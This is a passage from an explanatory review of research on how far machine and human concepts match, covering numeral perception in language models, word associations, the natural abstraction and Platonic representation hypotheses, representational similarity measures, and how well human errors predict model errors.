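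| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | −0.039 | 0.007 |

The improvement at 10 was small because the smooth scale already fitted well there. But the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the size of the average step between other neighbouring numbers. Around 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, steps were about the same size and the smooth scale fitted better in every model.

These controls are evidence that the effect comes from notation rather than quantity. The steps from 9 to 10 and from 14 to 15 both add one, but only the step from 9 to 10 adds a digit. The effect nearly disappeared with the made-up words, which had an order and an assumed boundary at the same place in the series but no change in notation. The Base version of Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed about the same effect as the version that had, so the effect comes from the original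 training on text.

The hot-and-cold control is weaker. Cacioli acknowledges that the line between hot and cold is vague. The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100, and changes in the number of digits within that range could have hidden a boundary at 22.

Two-digit numbers take up more tokens in Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, but this can't fully explain the gap, because Llama encodes both "9" and "10" as single tokens and still shows it. Cacioli concludes that the change in the number of characters is enough. However, Llama receives only an arbitrary index for each token, 24 for "9" and 605 for "10", so it must have learned the difference from how people use the two numerals. Many style guides, for example, tell writers to spell out numbers below 10, so "9" and "10" will tend to appear in different kinds of sentence. That would still be an effect of writing conventions rather than quantity.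 Testing the words "nine" and "ten" would help to separate the explanations, because neither word contains digits.

It is also unclear how much the gap affects what models do. Four of the models were at least 99.9% accurate at picking the larger of two numbers, so categorical perception could hardly improve their answers. They were somewhat more confident when the numbers had different digit counts. Cacioli then altered Llama's representations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the model's confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16, although the gap was clearly present there.

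People and language models both read numerals, so notation could contribute to a gap at 10 in both. Cacioli cites a 1981 experiment in which the speed at which people compared two-digit numbers changed abruptly between decades. But people also judge quantities without notation, for example when they look at a pile of apples. If notation causes the gap, it should not appear in those judgements, and humans and language models would share the bias only for written numbers.

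### Word associations

Two systems can have the same categories and still associate different words with the same cue. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) used 490 cue words and compared existing answers from 100 people per cue with 100 answers from each of three models. For "beach", people gave 30 different first answers, Mistral gave 17, Llama gave 4 and Qwen gave only "sand", which 47% of people also gave.

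Models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model divides each possible word's score by the temperature, and softmax then turns the results into probabilities. If one word scores 5 and another 3, the first is about 7.4 times (e²) as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and about 2.7 times (e¹) as likely at a temperature of 2. In the table, typicality is how popular an answer is among people, in standard deviations above the average for answers to the same cue.

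| Who answered | Different answers per cue, temperature 1 | Different answers per cue, temperature 2 | Typicality, temperature 1 | Typicality, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

People gave 38.4 different answers per cue, with a typicality of 1.67. Raising the temperature made Mistral's and Llama's answers more varied, but mostly by adding answers that few people give. Qwen's answers resembled those of one very typical person asked the same question 100 times. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that size may explain this, since Qwen is the largest of the three, but a comparison of three models from different developers can't establish that.

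Paris-Colombo and colleagues compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make the models' lists more varied, they told the models to answer as people in 30 different occupations. The human lists still covered a wider range of animals and made larger and less predictable jumps from one animal to the next. At some temperature settings, the models matched people on one of these measures, but they did not match them on all three at any setting.

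### Abstract concepts

The word "justice" doesn't refer to a single object that a person can see or touch. Many psychologists think people give such words meaning partly through experience, including feelings and social situations. For example, someone thinking about art might recall a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) tested whether language models make similar connections. The researchers asked 21 models to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, following an earlier study of people. Another model sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and associations with other words. The researchers calculated how often each type appeared for each noun, correlated these frequencies with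 the human ones, and averaged the four correlations.

The best model's answers had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave far more associations with other words than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. Even when a model mentioned the senses about as often as people did overall, it tended to do so for different nouns. Larger models did not reliably do better. When people re-sorted three models' answers, the correlations barely changed, so errors in the automatic sorting don't explain the gap.

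A second experiment, with 236 abstract words and a different set of answer types, produced a best correlation of about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. The low correlations therefore don't depend on one word list or one way of sorting answers. Translation may have contributed to the gap in the first experiment, because the original nouns were German and the models received English versions.

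The human ceiling may also make the models look worse than they are. It compares averages over groups of people, and averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. Chlapanis and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, but Qwen's word associations suggest that ten runs of one model may be closer to one person answering ten times than to ten people. A fairer comparison would include how well a single person's answers correlate with the group average. That correlation would be below 0.97, though the models would still favour word associations over emotions.

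The gap was much smaller when the researchers told models which qualities to consider. They asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover much of this information when asked for it, but use it less than people do when describing a concept freely.

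## Whether different systems converge on the same categories

The differences between human and machine categories might be temporary. People and machines learn about the same world, and if some ways of dividing it up lead to better predictions than others, all good learners may end up with those. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed one version of this argument, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in 2021. Four MIT researchers proposed another, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in 2024 and supported it with measurements on dozens of networks. If either is right, the overlap between human and machine categories should grow as machines improve.

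### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas. It contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room who wants to predict its effects needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, because molecular collisions scramble the other details.

1. In most systems, only a small part of the detail affects anything far away.
2. A short summary of that part is therefore enough to predict distant effects.
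3. The summary depends on the system rather than on who studies it, so very different learners will find roughly the same one.
4. Everyday human concepts, such as trees and cars, are mostly summaries of this kind.
5. So a capable machine will learn roughly the concepts that people use.

In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth gave conditions under which two learners should find the same summary. For a system with two parts, it must be possible to work out the summary from either part alone, and once the summary is known, one part must give no further information about the other.

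Suppose every coin in a bag lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and two observers each watch a different 1,000 flips of one coin. Either observer can tell which kind of coin it is with almost no risk of error. Once an observer knows the kind, the other observer's flips can't improve their predictions, so both will sort the coins into the same two groups. With only 3 flips each, an observer who goes by the majority is right 65% of the time, and the two observers agree only 54% of the time.

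If each coin instead has its own rate of heads, anywhere from 40% to 60%, observers who see enough flips will still agree on each coin's rate. But they have no reason to put a boundary in any particular place, so one observer might call a coin "heads-heavy" from 50% and another from 55%. The argument therefore predicts shared categories where the world has gaps, as between cats and dogs, but only a shared scale where the world varies smoothly, as with colours.

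The third premise also depends on learners needing to predict the same things. A program that only labels photographs does not need information about which animals bite, even if that is the most important fact about the animals for a person near them.

Two systems can make the same predictions but work differently inside. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies this with transducers, simple machines that have hidden states, receive inputs and produce outputs. In one example, a machine alternates between 0 and 1 for as long as it receives the input "continue". It needs only two hidden states, but a version with four behaves identically. Merging the four states in pairs gives the two-state version, so the two machines share a structure.

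Cifuentes proves that this doesn't hold in general. Some behaviours have several implementations that can't be mapped onto one another, even approximately. But if the hidden states are vectors and each step changes them linearly, then for a large class of behaviours, the smallest machines that behave almost alike also have almost the same structure. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks tend to implement such linear machines, but he knows of no experiment that has found one inside a modern network.

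### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained in different ways are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things on its wall. In this comparison, pictures and text are the shadows.

1. **One world.** Pictures and text are records of the same underlying events.
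2. **Many tasks.** Every task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so fewer are suitable for a network with many tasks than for one with few.
3. **Larger models.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.
4. **Simple solutions.** Many representations could fit the same data, but deep networks tend towards simple ones, and more strongly as they grow.

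If all four hold, networks should become more alike as they grow and take on more tasks.

The mathematical case for the first premise uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = ln(P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5%, and both together in 4%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(0.04 / 0.005), or about 2.1. Networks are often trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, the best solution to this task represents observations as vectors whose dot products equal their PMI plus a constant. If every event produces one picture and one caption, and no two events share either,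 the PMI is the same for pictures as for captions. A network that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions would then learn the same similarities.

Ordinary language doesn't meet this one-to-one condition. If captions call both robins and penguins "bird", the text network receives one item where the picture network receives two, so the text network can't learn how far apart robins and penguins are. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases, and suggest that two networks can then match only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share.

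The other premises also allow systems to form different representations. Networks with different training objectives may have different best representations, so making both networks larger may not make their representations more similar. What counts as simple depends on the learner's architecture, much as the similarity of swans and ducklings depended on which properties were chosen. People also choose the tasks, and Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human abilities. This could make the systems converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

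Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. More detailed captions also increased the resemblance. But the highest score was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

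### How researchers measure the similarity

Researchers compare two networks' representations by looking at how each network arranges the same items. They can't compare the representations number by number, because the fifth number in one network's list has no particular relation to the fifth in the other's. Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours, which is the fraction of an item's k closest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all the items.

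The table shows three imaginary models that place five animals on a single scale.

| Model | Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Salmon | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 31 |

With k = 2, the penguin's neighbours are the sparrow and robin in model A, but the salmon and trout in model B. The other four animals have the same two neighbours in both models, so the score for A and B is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. Models A and C score 1 because every animal has the same neighbours in both, even though the fish are much further from the birds in C.

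Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the whole set of items. For each model, it subtracts the average from every item, then takes the dot product of every pair. The score measures how well the two resulting tables match, with 1 meaning that they are proportional. When each item has only one number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two models' positions. It is 0.92 for A and B and 0.94 for A and C, so the disagreement about the penguin barely affects the score.

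### Why larger models can look more alike than they are

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. Even unrelated sets of numbers rarely have a correlation of exactly zero over a limited number of items. CKA adds up the squares of these chance correlations, so they can't cancel out, and wider networks have more of them.

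Centered kernel alignment (CKA) between two networks that produce only independent Gaussian noise is roughly d / (d + n), where n is the number of items and d is the number of values each network produces per item. With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 for d = 256, 0.5 for d = 1,024 and 0.8 for d = 4,096. The values in a real representation depend on one another, which reduces this inflation, but the score for unrelated networks still has no fixed baseline.

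The other reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks will match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The highest of many chance results is larger than a typical one, just as a single die roll averages 3.5 but the highest of ten averages about 5.8.

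Width has much less effect on mutual nearest neighbours, because the score expected by chance doesn't depend on d. If two networks are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in one network has a probability of k / (n − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in the other. For the five animals, that is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so the score of 0.8 for models A and B is only 0.3 above chance. For k = 10 and n = 1,001, the probability is 0.01. Choosing the best of many layers still inflates the score.

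To correct any measure for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data.

1. They compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. They shuffle which caption belongs to which picture, using the same shuffle for all layers, and find the highest score again.
3. They repeat this many times, for example 200.
4. They put the real score and the 200 shuffled scores in ascending order and take the 191st as a threshold, because about 95% of the scores lie at or below it.
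5. They calculate (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or use 0 if the real score is below the threshold.

A raw CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only slightly, to about 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models using 1,024 pictures and captions. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability.

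| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | how well one arrangement fits the other after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | which items are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After correction, the trend in the global measures weakened greatly, while agreement on which items are neighbours barely changed. But a version of CKA that depends only on short distances showed no agreement. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how close they place them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, whose work on categories discussed relations between things.

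### Shared neighbours with different boundaries

Two systems can agree completely on neighbours and still have different categories. Suppose a program groups animals that are less than 5 apart, and merges two groups if any animal in one is less than 5 from an animal in the other. In model A, the penguin and the salmon are 4 apart, so all five animals form one group. In model C they are 27 apart, so the birds and the fish form separate groups. Networks that share neighbours can also have metamers that only one of them accepts, since the comparisons use only ordinary pictures and captions.

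Agreement on neighbours also depends on how many items there are to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, the two kinds of model might find different good matches: a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

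When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model on each item's 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, was still between 0.35 and 0.62 in such large collections. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest 10, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same at every collection size. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the members of each category differently.

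Their figures support the second half of that conclusion less clearly. Using ImageNet pictures with detailed captions, they correlated distances in vision models with distances in language models. Within a category, the correlation reached 77% to 85% of the level that two vision models reach with each other. Between category averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 reached by the least similar pair of vision models. On this measure, agreement doesn't fall sharply within categories.

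Koepke and colleagues also tested whether language models still resemble vision models more as they get stronger, as the 2024 study had found. Language models that outperformed those in the 2024 study on tests of knowledge and reasoning were no more similar to vision models than the earlier ones were. When strength was measured by two tests of everyday language prediction, the trend partly continued. Captions longer than about 100 to 250 words brought little further improvement, so missing detail in short captions explains only part of the gap.

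Researchers also disagree about whether convergence is limited to neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that mutual nearest neighbours and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours looks at nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA looks at all items and uses distances. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Two networks agree if their trees contain the same links, whatever the lengths. After the shuffling correction, agreement on the trees still rose with the models' ability.

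The researchers then also required the lengths of shared links to match, and agreement fell as they made this requirement stricter. Some loss of agreement was almost inevitable because the strict settings are very demanding. Under one of them, a link whose length differs by 5% between the networks counts for less than a hundredth as much as a perfect match.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues challenged parts of all these results in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbour measure. Shi and colleagues also argue that the collapse in large collections comes at least partly from comparing ever shorter distances.

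Shi and colleagues' objection to the shuffling correction matters most for the Platonic hypothesis. The highest shuffled score may come from a layer with a high chance level, even if the highest real score comes from a different layer. The correction can then lower larger models' scores by more than chance had raised them. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, it turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the networks, the corrected trend kept its original direction. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

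Shi and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, two learners with different training objectives will agree on which pairs of items are closer than others but not on the distances. Both learn the same relation between items, but each converts it to distance differently. The paper's tests on real networks contradicted several predictions from the proofs, so this explanation is possible but not established.

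### Similarity that doesn't come from learning

Networks can also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to what they have learned about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions. The average similarity between trained models, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.612, compared with 0.864 between copies with random weights. Mutual nearest neighbours, another similarity measure, was also lower for the trained models, at 0.435 compared with 0.592. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture, and that training makes models less alike.

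The study did not apply the shuffling correction to CKA, but chance can't explain the neighbour scores, since with k = 5 and 800 problems the chance level for a single pair of layers is only about 0.006. Differences between the problems might explain them, because the problems came from four collections with different formats, and even an untrained network may group inputs by simple features such as length or repeated words. The comparison may also depend on the choice of layers. Elsewhere in the study, the trained models had average scores of 0.83 to 0.90, close to those of the untrained models.

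Those higher averages come from a comparison of easy and hard problems. The models resembled one another more on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If they were converging because they represent reality correctly, they should be more alike on the problems most of them solved, but this happened only in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to work alike. That would fit the premise that demanding tasks leave fewer suitable representations.

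Even a perfect match between two arrangements would not prove that the networks represent the same things. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply to networks a problem that Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also occurs when they see a horse in poor light. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "dog or horse in poor light", and the person has not made a mistake. A theory of representation has to explain why the state means "dog" and is therefore an error when a horse causes it.

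Similarity scores can't settle whether two systems share a category because they record only which states go with which inputs. For example, one instrument might respond to a plane's height and another to air pressure. Their readings would be arranged in the same way on every flight in steady weather, but a storm would change the pressure reading even if the plane stayed at the same height. Landau and Keren favour theories in which the meaning of a state depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. On such theories, to test whether two networks share the category "dog", researchers would have to find out what each network does with the relevant state, including what it treats as an error.

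Landau and Keren present the inflated similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues found as a practical case of Fodor's problem, but the two problems are different. Shuffling can remove chance similarity, but it can't show what a state refers to, however strong the remaining similarity is.

### How alike human brains are

Knowing how far people agree with one another helps in judging whether machines converge on human categories. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. They turned each person's responses into lists of numbers, using only that person's scans. A program then looked for a rotation that would line up one person's lists with another's. The two people had seen different photographs, so the program had no matching pairs to guide it.

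The researchers tested the rotations on 515 other photographs that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the program ranked the other person's matching response first 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. The distances between photographs correlated at 0.63 on average between people. People's responses are therefore similar enough to identify individual photographs, although the distances don't match exactly.

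In another test, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues translated each person's responses into the representations of an existing model before comparing people. The right picture then ranked first 44% to 48% of the time with three vision models and 35% of the time with a language model, so the models capture part of what people have in common. But the eight people share a species and a basic brain structure as well as a world, so their similarity doesn't show that a shared world alone would make a different kind of system converge with them.

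### Whether scale brings models closer to people

AI systems could converge with one another without becoming more like people, because they have similar architectures and overlapping training data from the internet. The 2022 study of human alignment by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that making vision models larger had essentially no effect on their agreement with human odd-one-out choices. Retraining on human judgements later improved that agreement without any increase in model size.

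Evidence from colour gives more support to the idea that AI systems converge with people. Huh and colleagues derived one map of colours from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and another from language models. Both roughly matched how people arrange colours by similarity, and earlier work they cite found that larger language models matched more closely. But digital cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. The photographs therefore already contain part of the human colour system, so the match isn't clear evidence that the world alone is enough to produce the human arrangement.

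During the 2010s, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict the activity of primate brains better, which Huh and colleagues count as evidence for their hypothesis. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Drew Linsley and colleagues argue that this relationship no longer holds. On three benchmarks of similarity to primate vision, they found that networks' scores levelled off, and in some cases fell, as the networks reached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that networks trained on huge internet datasets learn visual strategies that primates don't use.

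Other studies found less decline. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks in 2024 and found that agreement with human behaviour kept rising with scale, while the match to brain activity levelled off. Joséphine Raugel and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger versions of one vision model, DINOv3, matched human brain recordings better. More training also improved the match, as did using pictures of the kind people normally see. These comparisons were within a single model family, whereas the most accurate networks from different developers differ in many ways. Scale could therefore improve the match with humans while other changes that raise accuracy worsen it.

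Network size can also inflate the measured match to a brain. Researchers often measure this match by predicting brain activity from a weighted sum of a network's activations, and a wider network gives them more activations to fit. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work that raised this concern. A trend with size is more convincing if it remains after comparison with shuffled data or with untrained networks of the same width.

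Averages over many pictures may also hide where convergence happens. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found in 2024 that networks predict brain responses better for the sentences and pictures on which the networks agree with one another. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) extends this to the match between vision and language, which depends on how much vision models agree about the chosen pictures. So machines and people may converge on some things and not on others. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict agreement on items that clearly belong to one kind and disagreement on those that lie between kinds. Researchers could test this by checking whether people also find it hard to classify the pictures on which networks disagree.

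## Using human biases to predict what a machine will do

Two networks can arrange the same photographs in similar ways and still fail on different ones, and someone who relies on a machine mostly needs to know where it will fail. People usually predict each other's mistakes by imagining themselves in the other person's place. A driver who knows that low sun would hide a cyclist from her expects it to hide the cyclist from other drivers too. This works because other drivers have similar eyes and experience of roads, so whatever would cause her mistake is present in them too.

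People also use their own perceptual biases to predict what a machine will do, but this works only if the cause of the bias is present in the machine too. Most faces in photographs are upright, so a network trained on photographs could miss a flipped mouth in an upside-down face for the same reason a person does. But a person looking at a picture of a cat with elephant skin would have no reason to expect a network to label it "elephant", as some networks do.

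### What people expect after seeing one answer

People also judge a machine by what they have already seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, and the survey produced 18,972 of these judgements.

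For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict. BERT would rank a pair that changed people's estimate above one that did not about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a correct one (32%).

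Such generalising makes sense with people, because those who can do harder tasks can usually do easier ones. Someone who can solve an economics problem, for example, can nearly always do simple sums. But Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered a question about income and saving correctly and got basic arithmetic wrong. It also worked out which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle about her teammate.

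To find out how much such surprises matter, Vafa and colleagues scored people's expectations by

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is a person's confidence that it will, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. They averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average. An α of 1 describes someone who uses the model whenever b is at least 50%, and an α of 99 describes someone who requires 99%. When α was 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models, at 0.569. When α was 99, it had the lowest, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca had 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

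The reversal is small, though. With an α of 99, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, so it is close to the average of 1 − b for those questions. People's confidence in answers that turned out to be wrong was therefore a little over 60% for all eight models, and GPT-4's disadvantage was only about one percentage point. The confidence values were also BERT's estimates of what people would think, learned from participants who did not know which model they were judging. The study is better evidence that people expect too much of models in general than that they expect too much of the best ones.

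### How far human answers predict a model's

The failures at simple sums came from an earlier generation of models, but a later and much broader test also found that people are an imperfect guide to what models will do. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 a set of 258 published experiments on commonsense reasoning about topics such as blame, other people's goals and how objects move. For each experiment, the researchers squared the correlation between the models' average responses and people's, which gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for.

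| Material | Best model and people | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Knowing how people respond would therefore account for a little over half of the variation in the best model's responses to text and images, and less than half for video. Faulty data probably doesn't explain the gap, because when 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their responses matched the original human responses more closely (0.84) than the responses of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.62).

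Better reasoning by the models does not seem to explain the gap either. In the eleven experiments that reported people's accuracy, people scored 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, most of the experiments had no correct answer, so this comparison covers only a small part of the collection.

Even within one topic, Gemini matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes when the experiments came from the same published paper. A forecaster who learns that a model gives human-like moral judgements in one experiment therefore can't assume it will do so in another.

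### Whether people and machines fail on the same items

Two observers can each be right 80% of the time and never fail on the same picture. Error consistency measures how often two observers are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), using a statistic called κ (kappa) that Jacob Cohen had published in 1960:

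κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies, and the observers "agree" on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. A κ of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

Suppose a person recognises 90% of 1,000 pictures and a machine recognises 80%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 720 pictures and both wrong on 20, so the expected agreement would be 0.74. The table shows the agreement actually observed.

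| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 750 | 150 | 900 |
| Person wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The observed agreement is (750 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.80, so κ is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. The person's errors help somewhat in predicting the machine's, because the machine fails on half of the pictures that the person gets wrong, compared with 20% of all pictures. But 150 of the machine's 200 errors are on pictures that the person recognises, so someone who expected it to fail only where the person does would miss three quarters of its errors.

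κ takes no account of which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network calls it a lorry, they count as agreeing.

κ also depends on the two accuracies, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains. When the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of answers that one observer would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same agreement. When they differ, κ can't reach 1. In the example, the person and the machine can agree on at most 90% of the pictures, which limits κ to 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62. If one observer never makes a mistake, κ is 0 however well the other does. A machine much better or worse than people will therefore have a low κ even if the same pictures are hard for both. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people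 get right half the time, which removes this problem.

Early measurements suggested that networks were becoming more like people in which pictures they got wrong. *Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022) describes a 2021 comparison that used distorted photographs. Standard networks failed on some pictures that every person recognised, and recognised some that no person could. Networks trained on far more data failed more often on the same pictures as people, and the amount of training data mattered more than the type of network.

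Klein and colleagues reanalysed that comparison, which covered 52 models, and calculated how uncertain each value of κ was. They found that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but many of the differences between models could be due to chance. Even with 400 pictures, the range of plausible values for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines. Rankings of models by how human their errors are therefore deserve little trust unless they include such ranges.

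*LAION-C* (2025), a test built from pictures unlike those in the models' training data, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) made a similar comparison using recordings from monkeys' brains. The average κ was 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.22 between monkeys, and 0.23 between networks. The paper also suggests that differences in accuracy partly explain the low consistency that earlier studies found between people and models.

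Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that even models more accurate than people overall made consistently different mistakes. They used this difference to build a simple method of combining a person's answers with a model's, which did better than the person, the model or a pair of models. The 1,000 pictures above show why combining answers can help. The person and the machine share only 50 errors, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would be right 95% of the time. If the machine had been wrong on every picture the person got wrong, the same method could not have exceeded 90%.

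### Human names for machine categories

Researchers can instead try to predict what a machine will do from what happens inside it. In interpretability research, they look for internal features of a network, such as a unit or a direction in its representations, and work out what each responds to. They usually name each feature with an ordinary word, and people then expect the feature to match what they understand by that word. The VGG-16 dimension that looked like "animal" but gave high values to cages would mislead anyone who relied on its name.

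Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such features need new words. One example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit reported by OpenAI in 2017, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. People mean much the same thing by "sentiment", but what the unit responds to may differ from that meaning in systematic ways. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest writing the unit's label as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that nobody has yet worked out where it differs. Researchers like to find human concepts in networks, and a familiar label makes it easy to stop looking once they find something close.

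They also tried adding words to a language model's vocabulary. They used examples of preferred responses to adjust only the list of numbers that encodes each new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word controlled the length of responses and another controlled their variety, so both communicated a human concept to the model. A third word stood for the model's own standard of a good response. Forecasters need words of this kind because they could help people find out what the model's standard is.

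One objection is that people can describe any concept with existing words, at length if necessary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome to combine and reuse, as they would be if we had no word for "house". Another objection is that machine concepts will approach human ones as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues answer that adversarial examples are likely to persist, and that machines which surpass people will widen the gap. This reply is weaker, because a machine can surpass people by calculating further with familiar concepts. The evidence on convergence is also unsettled, and the argument assumes from the start that machine and human concepts differ. Even so, the advice about labels is sound for any feature whose boundaries nobody has checked. A new name can't replace that check, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without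 understanding it.

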